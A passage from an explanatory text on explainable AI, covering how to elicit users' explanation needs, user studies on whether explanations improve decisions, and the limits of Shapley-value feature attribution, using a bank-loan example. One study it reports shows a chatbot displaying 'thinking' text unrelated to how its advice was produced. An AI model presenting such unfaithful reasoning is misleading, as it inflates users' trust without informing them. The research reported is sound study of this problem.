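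Offering examples is the usual way to help people who can't imagine the situation, but it also makes it easy for them to say yes. In the study by Jin and colleagues described earlier, participants imagined using AI for a task and then picked cards with possible explanations, so both problems could have affected their answers.

Asking about recent experience can reduce hypothetical bias. The diary study asked people about systems they were then using, and the employees in the German consultancy had the actual program in front of them. Deters and colleagues asked participants to name the three programs they had used most recently before asking what they had needed explained. This approach depends on memory and doesn't work for a system that doesn't exist yet. A bank could question refused applicants within a few days of the decision, but it would have to make clear that their answers would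 not affect their next application.

### Watching what people do

A more thorough remedy is to watch what people do, instead of asking them, when they have a real task and getting an explanation takes some effort. Deters, Droste and colleagues (2023) proposed such a technique in *Explanations on Demand*. They made explanations available at every point in a program and recorded which ones participants opened. Opening an explanation takes time and interrupts the task, so people have a reason not to open one.

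Before the study can start, someone has to write an explanation for every part of the program, including explanations that nobody will open. Deters and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the technique, later called it infeasible in practice, especially for large systems. With a deep network, the designers may not even have a truthful explanation to put behind the button. The recorded clicks also leave out any question the designers didn't think of, and an applicant who wrongly believes that debts caused the refusal has no reason to click on anything.

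People's behaviour may reveal that they need an explanation even when they can't ask for one. In the same 2025 paper, 66 people recalled what they had done when they last needed something explained. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 kinds of behaviour, such as giving up on an action or repeating it, along with events in the system, physical reactions and emotions. The most common behaviour was going back and forth between parts of the program, mentioned 44 times.

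These signs seem to work best for needs about operating the software and about the system's behaviour. Of 99 needs about operating the software, 82 came with behaviour that a program could in principle detect. So did about 90 per cent of the 35 needs about the system's behaviour, which is encouraging for a bank. But only 4 of the 15 needs about domain knowledge and 1 of the 11 about privacy and security came with such behaviour. Domain knowledge was the largest category in the comparison at the German consultancy, so software that relied only on these signs would probably have missed many of the employees' questions.

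The participants reported these behaviours from memory, and nobody has yet tested how often people do the same things without needing an explanation. A person who goes back and forth between two pages may just be comparing them. In the loan case there may be no behaviour to observe, because an applicant can read a letter at home, misunderstand it and do nothing further.

### A watch that measures stress

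Bodily reactions might reveal needs that aren't visible on the screen. Deters, Droste and Schneider tested this in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation* with nine people who wore a biometric watch while working in Microsoft Excel. Most of the work was routine, but three tasks were meant to make people want an explanation. In one, they had to rotate text 45 degrees without being told how. In another, they followed instructions for making a graph, but the result looked different from the picture they had seen. In the third, they had to make a pivot table without being told what one is.

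The researchers first went through the screen recordings, looking for long pauses, wrong entries and odd mouse movements. They concluded that five people had needed an explanation for the rotated text and seven for the graph, but none for the pivot table. Then they looked for peaks in the data from the watch.

Heart rate and skin temperature did not help identify moments of need. Electrodermal activity, which measures how well the skin conducts electricity and rises under stress, peaked during only 5 of the 12 moments. Four of the nine people had no peaks, and the peaks that did occur were correct 68 per cent of the time. The other usable signal, blood volume pulse, detected 7 of the 12 moments, but 73 per cent of its 112 alarms were false.

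The researchers point out that false alarms matter less with many users, because several people are unlikely to become stressed at the same point by chance. That would help a company find confusing parts of a program, but not learn what any one user needs. In their 2025 paper, Deters and colleagues judged such data not yet good enough to detect needs reliably.

The recordings also can't show whether everyone could follow the steps without knowing what a pivot table was, or whether some people were puzzled but carried on without showing it. The experiment had no questionnaire to settle this, though the researchers planned to add one. A peak in stress during a task wouldn't show what caused it either. An applicant opening a letter from the bank, for example, would have good reason to be stressed before reading it.

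### What people have already written

App reviews come from people who used a product in real life and chose to write about it, so hypothetical bias and the why-not mentality are not much of a concern. How often reviews contain explanation needs depends heavily on what counts as a need. Unterbusch and colleagues counted only gaps that the user asks about and found roughly one need for every 20 reviews. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) drew on a dataset in which 2,186 of 4,495 reviews, nearly half, contained a need. This dataset includes implicit needs, which a reader has to infer from a complaint. The choice of apps and reviews may also account for some of the difference.

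Complaints are difficult to interpret. Obaidi and colleagues note that users often express needs as vague or emotional remarks, and nobody can ask the reviewer what they meant. Someone who writes that an app "makes no sense" may want an explanation, a different design or a refund. Reviews also leave out people who were confused and said nothing. A bank's applicants don't usually review its credit model, although the bank could read their letters of complaint.

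Chatbot conversations are a richer source because users can question an answer immediately. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to make available. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified these replies as checking, if the user asked for evidence, the basis for a claim or confirmation; challenging, if the user disputed or corrected the answer; or accepting, if the user simply went on.

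Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of these replies. This is well above the 7 per cent in the diary study, but it doesn't measure how often users need explanations. Someone who writes "The notice says Monday" is correcting a mistake and may not want anything explained. Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable replies, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people began by asking for technical help (14.0 per cent) than when they began by asking for help with writing (5.2 per cent).

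Biswas and Lin tried to predict users' replies, with poor results. Accurate predictions could let designers have an explanation ready when a user is about to question an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592. Predictions based on features of the answer, such as links or expressions of uncertainty, scored 0.551.

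The biggest gap in the logs is in the replies marked as accepting. A user who looked up the answer elsewhere and then carried on appears to have accepted it, as does one who believed a false answer. Users who gave up and left don't appear at all, because the study included only those who sent another message. People may also fail to notice that there is anything to ask for. Some who read "research shows" will assume that somebody has checked, though others will ask which research. The researchers' software found that 31.9 per cent of answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. A small check suggested that about a third of the 31.9 per cent were false detections, but even without those, far more answers invoked an authority than contained a web address.

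The sorting is uncertain. One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had marked as checking and 200 it had marked as challenging, and agreed with 89 per cent of the first group and 92 per cent of the second. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed. Logs from the bank's own chatbot could still be very useful, since they would record what applicants asked, in their own words, when the questions arose.

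### Why these needs are hard to put into words

*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck, which suggest that people who build AI systems are no better than the people who use them at stating explanation needs. Eight engineers and researchers tried to work out what Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance feature they knew from their work, should explain. Three used interviews, three brainstormed, and two used task analysis, breaking an activity into steps and working out what each step requires.

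They did this while thinking aloud. In a think-aloud session, people say what is going through their minds as they work, so that researchers learn about a difficulty when it occurs and don't have to rely on the person's memory. (The method is most common in tests of how easy software is to use.)

The participants interpreted the word "explanation" differently depending on their jobs, and the interviews produced vague or conflicting requirements. The brainstorming group kept turning to performance and safety, which were familiar and easier to measure. A few people also dominated the discussion. Those who used task analysis couldn't easily say where in the work an explanation belonged.

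The findings are preliminary, and eight specialists at one company, none of them taking part as a truck driver, are weak evidence about what end users can express. Still, if people with years of experience in driver assistance can't agree on what an explanation is, a bank shouldn't expect good answers if it asks applicants "What explanations do you need?" This is a reason to phrase needs as ordinary questions, as the question bank does, and to include an introduction like the one in the German interviews.

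Thinking aloud also has limits. People can only voice the difficulties they notice, and having to talk may make them look for something to comment on. A usability study cited in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2027) compared a think-aloud test with experts who only read descriptions of the software. The test missed 42 per cent of the types of problem, which only the experts found. Another 34 per cent were found only by the test, and 24 per cent by both methods.

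### Asking about one step at a time

Burgath and colleagues wanted to know whether users could also find explanation needs by reading a use case table. Such a table describes a task in numbered steps, including what the user does, how the system responds and what happens if something goes wrong. For the loan, one step might be "The applicant enters their existing debts" and a later one "The system estimates the probability that the applicant will fail to repay". Software teams often write these tables before there is a program to test.

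Thirteen employees of the company Avacon Netz read twelve of these tables. Six described Envilio, a specialised program for designing electrical grids, which the company had recently introduced, and six described Microsoft Teams, which everyone already used. Each step had a box beside it for anything that needed explaining. The sessions lasted 40 to 50 minutes and yielded 153 needs for explanation, or about 12 per person.

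The German interviews produced roughly the same result when participants saw the categories first, as they did here. The interviews took less time, about 34 minutes, but required an interviewer. Readers named 105 needs for Envilio and only 48 for Teams, although the tables for Teams had slightly more steps. They may have named fewer for Teams because it is meant for everyone, or because people had grown used to it.

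The kinds of need are more relevant to AI than those from the personnel program. The largest category was the system's behaviour, with 67 needs, followed by operating the software with 52 and domain knowledge with 23. The researchers think the format partly explains why behaviour came first, since a sentence that begins "the system does" prompts the reader to ask how or why. The tables produced only one need about the user interface, which is unsurprising because they don't show any screens.

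The employees had less trouble than the specialists at Daimler Truck who used task analysis, perhaps because the employees only had to react to a finished list of steps. The specialists had to work out which steps needed an explanation and what the explanation should achieve.

But a text box beside every step encourages people to write something, and reading about a task is very different from doing it. It is not known whether the employees would have had these 153 needs while using the programs. Knowing the software probably also helped them picture the steps, and people reading a table for an unfinished system would not have that knowledge. Burgath and colleagues plan to try the method in a current software project and check whether the needs people write down arise when they use the resulting software.

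## Whether the explanations people prefer help them

Even if the employees at Avacon Netz really have every need they wrote down, explanations that meet those needs might not improve their work. People can like an explanation, feel that they understand the system and trust it more, but still make as many mistakes as before.

### Four results that are easy to confuse

Suppose the bank clerk can accept or override the network's recommendation for each application. The bank then adds explanations, and the clerk likes them. The clerk may also feel that the network now makes sense, but may be mistaken. The 28 people described earlier, who predicted a language model's answers, became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

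Biswas and Lin note that research on how people work with machines treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. A clerk who says the network is trustworthy may still check every file, and one who distrusts it may accept its recommendations to save time. The clerk may also make better decisions, which means accepting more of the sound recommendations, overriding more of the unsound ones, or both.

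According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a user study typically measures how well people perform, whether they know when to trust the system, or what they report about their own understanding and trust. A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. In this invented example, the clerk handles 100 difficult applications, and the network gets half of them right.

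| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Unsound recommendations accepted (of 50) | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| All recommendations accepted | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Clerk's trust in the network (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

With the persuasive explanation, the clerk accepts ten more sound recommendations and ten more unsound ones. Trust and reliance both rise, but the number of right decisions stays at 60. The informative explanation leads to 20 more right decisions, but a study that measured only trust or agreement would have found no effect from it.

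These results depend on how often the network is right. If it were right on 80 of the 100 applications and the clerk accepted the same proportions as in the table, the persuasive explanation would raise the number of right decisions from 60 to 72. But the clerk would be no better at spotting the network's mistakes, and could have made 80 right decisions by accepting everything without reading it. So when a study uses an AI that is usually right, an explanation that only persuades people can appear to help them.

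### Easy to read, or easy to use

In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) asked 231 people to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do next on a motorway. Each person answered four questions, received an explanation of how the car makes decisions, and answered the questions again. The explanation was a decision tree, text generated from the tree, a simplified version of that text, or a short computer program. All four explanations described the same rules.

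People who got the simplified text rated their explanation as more useful than people who got the tree did. But the tree led to better predictions. People who got the tree answered an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people who got the simplified text. None of the formats had a detectable effect on trust.

Although trees had the advantage overall, participants with little experience of computer science improved more with the simplified text. These results are hard to reconcile, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience in the subject. The size of the trees' advantage may therefore depend on how the analysis treats a minority. For a bank whose applicants mostly have no technical training, the result for inexperienced readers matters more, and the simplified text, which was the popular format, also helped those readers more.

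### Fitting explanations to what people like

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of giving people the explanations they prefer. Participants directed a self-driving car through a simulated city with roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and gave its reason as a sentence, a decision tree or a feature-importance map, which was a picture of the street with the relevant parts highlighted.

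About 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and made those for wrong suggestions refer to something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. They told participants about this rule and advised them to do the opposite of what such an explanation recommended. The main measure was how much of the wrong advice participants accepted.

In an initial study, 30 people used each of three formats (sentences, maps and decision trees) for three journeys. They liked sentences best and trees least. On average, they also accepted less wrong advice with sentences than with maps. But they made fewer mistakes in a row with trees, which took longest to read, than with either other format, perhaps because they could see where they had misread the previous tree. Individual preferences also poorly predicted which format a person would do best with. For example,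 people who liked maps best did not perform best with maps.

The researchers then built software that chose the format for each person. It kept two sets of probabilities, one based on whether the person had said yes or no to seeing more of each format, and the other on the mistakes the person had made with it. A neural network predicted the person's next turn, and the software combined the two sets:

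chance of a format = λ × (chance by preference) + (1 − λ) × (chance by performance)

The weight λ is high when the person seems about to take the right turn and low when a mistake is likely. Suppose the software would show a driver a map 70 per cent of the time if it used only the driver's preferences, and 10 per cent of the time if it used only the driver's mistakes. It shows a map 64 per cent of the time when λ is 0.9 and 16 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1.

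Sixty people each tried this balanced method and one alternative. Software that followed preferences alone got significantly more "yes" answers during the journeys than the balanced method did, but people using it also accepted significantly more wrong advice and took longer routes. Afterwards, they did not rate the preference-only version as better suited to their preferences, and if anything they rated it lower.

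People drove about as well with software that considered only performance as with the balanced method, and they rated the two about the same. Silva and colleagues suggest that people didn't mind seeing formats they had asked not to see, as long as they were making progress.

These comparisons are small, and most participants were university students. Only 12 people compared the balanced method with the preference-only version. The software also needed to know the correct turn at every junction to count mistakes, whereas a bank rarely knows straight away whether a decision was right. Most importantly, every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that revealed the mistake, which a real network's explanations may not do. Even so, some participants recognised bad advice and followed it because it pointed towards their destination and they hoped it would be right this time.

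### Judging answers with and without the model's reasoning

Experiments can measure how a language model's reasoning trace affects the people who read it, whether or not the trace is faithful.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument about physics or mathematics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

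Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. The last column below gives the share of responses in which people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

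| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

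People rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although the model that wrote the argument had played no part in reaching that answer. A designer who chose by ratings would have picked this argument, even though it led people to accept the most wrong answers. The reasoning trace got the lowest rating but tied for the most correct judgements.

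Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. An explanation that merely persuades should make people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, but the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Readers of the summary accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

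The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation. It was 41.9 per cent among those who saw the trace and 40.9 per cent among those who saw the two-sided arguments.

The differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 58.0 and 54.2 per cent is about four judgements. Even the best groups were right only 60.4 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The two-sided arguments led people to accept fewer wrong answers than the trace did, but also fewer right ones. If the clerk had to choose between them, it would make sense to consider which is worse, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

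### When people know something the AI does not

The clerk may have information that the network lacks, such as a new job the applicant mentioned. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people acting as hiring managers.

Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision.

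One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second saw brief reasoning and a third saw a longer version, both prepared from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When people had no extra information, their final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7 per cent of the time without reasoning, 90.0 per cent with brief reasoning and 90.7 per cent with the longer version. Once they knew about personality fit, agreement fell to 77.3, 81.3 and 81.7 per cent respectively. People relied on the AI less when they knew more than it did, but those who saw its reasoning still followed its advice more often than those who did not. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

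Knowing about personality fit improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they were shown no reasoning, 16.2 when they were shown brief reasoning and 15.0 when they were shown the longer version. Chen and colleagues plausibly interpret the smaller gains as reasoning "crowding out" what people know. But the gains are measured against the first 20 candidates, where showing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate, so they may be smaller partly because those people started out more accurate.

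The effect on agreement is also modest, at four percentage points. The paper's title refers to trust, but the experiment measured agreement, which is closer to reliance. The result is still worrying in the clerk's case, because the bank employs a clerk partly to notice things that aren't in the file.

### Reasoning with mistakes in it

If people read a model's reasoning critically, a bad argument should make them doubt it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each saw one picture, a description of a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or made up a detail.

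| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and inventions, and trusted the system less when they did. They usually overlooked missing steps, which were also the most common flaw the researchers found in untampered reasoning from six models. Some readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, as people do in conversation. But a loan applicant would find it hard to recognise that an explanation was incomplete if it left out their short credit history, because nothing in the text would look wrong.

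People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while people who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Trust was also closely linked to whether people agreed with the verdict. These results don't prove that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless, and participants made no decision that could turn out well or badly. Asking them directly about errors probably made them read more carefully than they would at home.

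Tone mattered as well. When the reasoning contained phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5 per cent of people reported an error, compared with 47.0 per cent for neutral wording. Their trust was the same in both cases. (These averages seem to include the sound reasoning, so people may have raised fewer false alarms as well as missing more errors.)

### Thinking written for display

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, separated the display of thinking from the answer. They had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two groups then saw a panel for five seconds in which the chatbot appeared to think, either about being supportive and non-judgemental or about relying on expert knowledge. A third group saw no thinking.

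A language model wrote the text in the panel from a separate instruction to describe the chatbot's values. The instruction for the advice was the same for all three groups, so the "thinking" did not describe how the advice was produced.

The text still changed people's impressions of the chatbot. They rated it 71.6 out of 100 for understanding the user and being trustworthy with the expert text, and 61.7 without any text. The supportive text raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 on the same scale. One participant felt that the chatbot had taken time to think the problem through and give "a logical answer". Another was willing to accept the advice because the chatbot expressed empathy. However, some participants found the supportive text patronising or fake.

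The text had no significant effect on how competent or respectful the chatbot seemed, or on whether people wanted to use it again. The group without thinking text also had no five-second pause with a moving animation. Several people said they liked the chatbot taking its time, so the pause may explain part of the result. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone followed or benefited from the advice. But a designer who asked these people whether they wanted to see the chatbot's thinking would have heard plenty of praise for the text, even though it revealed nothing about where the advice came from.

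### Explanations that did help

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant documents and the other was worse, either because the model had used no documents or because the answer covered only part of the topic. The workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation of each. The explanations were truthful and quite blunt, with wording such as "no traceable origin" to describe a response.

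The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. The study had no group that judged the pairs twice without explanations, and labeling an answer as having no sources makes it fairly obvious which one the researchers considered worse. Still, the explanations gave people a relevant fact that they couldn't have learned from the answers alone.

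This suggests why some explanations improve judgement and others only affect trust. An explanation can help people tell good outputs from bad ones if it looks different in the two cases and they can recognise the difference. The planted clues in the driving study met this condition, as did the notes about missing sources. A fluent argument for an answer may look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Apparent evidence isn't enough either, since Biswas and Lin point to research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

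A small experiment in *LLM4Trust* (2026) had a more favourable result for a model's own reasoning. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without step-by-step explanations from a language model. The explanations increased their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. The explanations may have helped, but if the model was usually right, the volunteers could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

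### In defence of preferences

Preferences still matter, because people may not read an explanation they dislike. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, one participant ignored a detailed text and relied on the video of the car instead. Some of Łajewska and Balog's participants dismissed source lists for questions they considered a matter of opinion. Participants in the driving study tolerated formats they disliked, but they were in a paid session with an explanation at every junction, while an applicant who receives a letter at home can throw it away.

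A person's preference can also show which format they can use. Someone who asks for text because decision trees confuse them may be judging their own ability correctly, and the results for people with little computing experience are consistent with that.

Nearly all of these experiments also put people in the clerk's position, deciding whether to accept a recommendation. The refused applicant has no such decision to make. They may want to contest the refusal, and counting correct judgements doesn't show whether an explanation gave them grounds to do so. They may also want the bank to treat them as a person who deserves reasons.

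For needs like that, what people say is often the best evidence available. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked people about AI explanations of their health. Some participants didn't want the AI to compare them with others, because "everyone has different personal context". A few thought that such explanations should come from human experts, including one who would "rather hear this from a human". Showing that they would have understood the AI's version equally well wouldn't address their objection.

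This defence has limits, because people can succeed or fail at contesting a decision. A letter that feels respectful but gives the wrong reason may lead the applicant to appeal on grounds unrelated to the refusal.

### Testing a need that users have stated

The bank can use interviews and surveys to learn what applicants and clerks would like explained. To find out whether an explanation helps, the bank has to give it to some of them and compare their results with those of people who didn't get it.

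For clerks, the test should use old applications whose outcomes the bank knows, including plenty that the network got wrong. The bank should count separately how often clerks accept sound recommendations and how often they accept unsound ones, since total acceptances can rise without any improvement in the clerks' judgement. The test should also include cases in which the clerk has information the network lacks. The bank should ask clerks about liking and trust too, but shouldn't treat the answers as a measure of good decisions.

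Another group of clerks could receive a plausible explanation that is unrelated to the recommendation, like the thinking text in the chatbot study. If it increases trust as much as the real explanation does, the clerks are probably not responding to the real explanation's content. The bank should do this only with old cases and tell the clerks afterwards.

When the explanation is a chain of reasoning, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes more specific tests of whether users can identify what each step contributes and find the faulty step, and whether their trust fits the evidence they can see.

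Explanations for applicants need a different test. If applicants have asked for the main factors behind a refusal, the bank could send those factors to half of a group of refused applicants, then ask the whole group what they would change before applying again. Its engineers could enter those changes into the network and see whose estimates fall below 20 per cent. Real applicants are preferable to volunteers, who may answer differently because they are only imagining a refusal (hypothetical bias). To test whether the letter helps people contest a decision, the bank could count how many applicants with a known error in their file notice the error.

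If the list of factors makes no difference, the applicants may still have been right that they needed an explanation, because they don't know what to change. People can recognize that they don't understand something but misjudge which explanation would help. The bank would then have to try another one, such as telling applicants how much less debt they would have needed to be approved.

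## What feature attribution can and cannot tell a user

A bank that wants to list the main factors behind a refusal will probably use feature attribution. American lenders typically choose the reasons in their refusal letters this way, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024). Feature attribution was also the most popular kind of explanation in the card study by Jin and colleagues. The numbers it assigns to an applicant's facts look easy to understand, but they measure something narrower than most readers would expect.

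### How to compute a Shapley value

SHAP, one of the methods lenders use most, estimates Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

The calculation needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of every feature. Starting from the baseline, a program switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order, so the program repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

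Take a model that multiplies two features, f = x1·x2. The actual input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

| Order | Change when x1 goes from 0 to 1 | Change when x2 goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 |
| x2 first | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 | f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each feature gets an attribution of 1/2, but returning either one to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0. A user who thinks 1/2 means the output would have been half as large without that feature is therefore wrong about both features.

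Other models produce the same attributions and respond quite differently when a feature disappears. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) points out that Shapley values cannot show whether a model needs both features or whether one is redundant. Suppose the baseline applicant has an estimate of 11 per cent and the refused applicant has 31 per cent. The attributions give ten percentage points each to high debts and a short credit history. At least three kinds of network would produce these numbers:

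| How the network treats the two facts | Attribution to each | Estimate without the debts |
|---|---|---|
| It raises the estimate only if both are present | +10 | 11% |
| It adds ten points for each | +10 | 21% |
| It adds 20 points if at least one is present | +10 | 31% |

The bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent, so clearing the debts would get this applicant a loan only if the network's output depends on the two facts in combination. The letter would look the same in all three cases.

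An exact calculation of Shapley values has to consider every combination of present and absent features. There are 1,048,576 combinations for 20 features and more than a trillion for 40, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. But the values in the table are exact, so more computing power would not remove the ambiguity.

### The sum property and the baseline

Shapley values have the sum property, which means that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. If the average applicant has an estimate of 12 per cent, the attributions for someone with 31 per cent must add up to 19 points. For example, debts could account for plus nine, income for minus four and everything else for plus 14. (Researchers usually call this property completeness or efficiency, but it doesn't mean that the explanation covers everything that mattered.)

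The sum property is useful for checking that the program hasn't lost part of the difference. Attributions add up like the items on a bill, but each one depends on the baseline. Suppose a network adds one point against an applicant for every £1,000 of debt, and the applicant owes £8,000. Compared with an average applicant who owes £10,000, the debts contribute minus two points. Compared with an average accepted applicant who owes £5,000, they contribute plus three. Both numbers are correct, but a letter explaining the decision would list the debts in the applicant's favour if it used the first comparison and against the applicant if it used the second.

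The bank also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two common rules. One replaces absent features with baseline values, which can create people who don't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history. The other averages the output over people who share the features that are present. This avoids such impossible combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the network never uses. If the network used only income, and postcode predicted income perfectly in the bank's data, the averaging rule would split the credit equally between income and postcode, while the replacement rule would give postcode none.

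### Why attributions do not reveal how the output responds

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a whole family of methods can fail to show how a model responds to changes. Their theorem has three premises:

- The attribution method has the sum property.
- The method is linear. If the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
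- The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet the conditions on the method. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Suppose an applicant sees only the attributions and wants to know whether slightly more debt would raise or lower the estimate. For any rule the applicant uses to decide, the class contains models on which the rule does no better than guessing. More precisely, the rule's success rate when the estimate would rise and its success rate when the estimate would fall add up to at most 1 in the worst case. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1 (1/2 plus 1/2), as does always answering "rise" (1 plus 0).

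A feature's attribution alone does not tell a user which way the output will go if the feature's value changes. For example, the line f(x) = x/2 and the curve f(x) = 2.5x − x² each have one feature, and both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The sum property therefore requires the attribution at x = 2 to be 1 for both. But when x increases to 2.1, the line rises to 1.05 while the curve falls to 0.84.

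If x is the applicant's debt and the output is the risk, reducing the debt from 2 to 1.9 raises the risk from 1 to 1.14. The applicant would have to get the debt below 0.5 to bring the risk below its starting level.

The sum property fixes the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the applicant, but not how the output changes between them, and in a flexible model it can change in almost any way. Adding features doesn't help. If the other 19 facts contribute separately, linearity makes the attribution for debt the same as if debt were the only feature, so the line and the curve remain indistinguishable. Bilodeau and colleagues draw similar conclusions about using feature attribution to advise people how to get a better result and to spot inputs that a model shouldn't rely on.

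The theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't imply that attributions mislead people about every network, and a linear model can't produce the curve. The theorem also doesn't cover methods without the sum property, such as reporting the model's slope at the applicant's position. That slope is 0.5 for the line and −1.5 for the curve, so it correctly predicts the effect of a small change, though not of a large one.

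Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem makes a different claim, and SHAP has both of the properties in the theorem's premises. The attributions in the example are correct, because both functions rise by 1 between 0 and 2, but it is a mistake to treat them as a forecast.

### The disagreement problem

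Different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had encountered these disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy contribute positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several people. The methods differed more on the loan data, which had 20 features instead of seven. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. But some pairs consistently gave similar results, and SHAP and LIME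 gave very similar results for photographs when they scored large patches instead of single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do, and a bank clerk is unlikely to do better.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For the curve above, the Shapley value at x = 2 is +1 and the slope is −1.5, and both are correct despite their opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues included methods of both kinds, so they were bound to find some disagreement.

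Even methods that share the sum property can disagree. Camburu discusses a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, applied to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because raising the 3 would change nothing. Shapley values split the credit equally, because removing either number would make the output 0. The inventors of Integrated Gradients considered the choice subjective.

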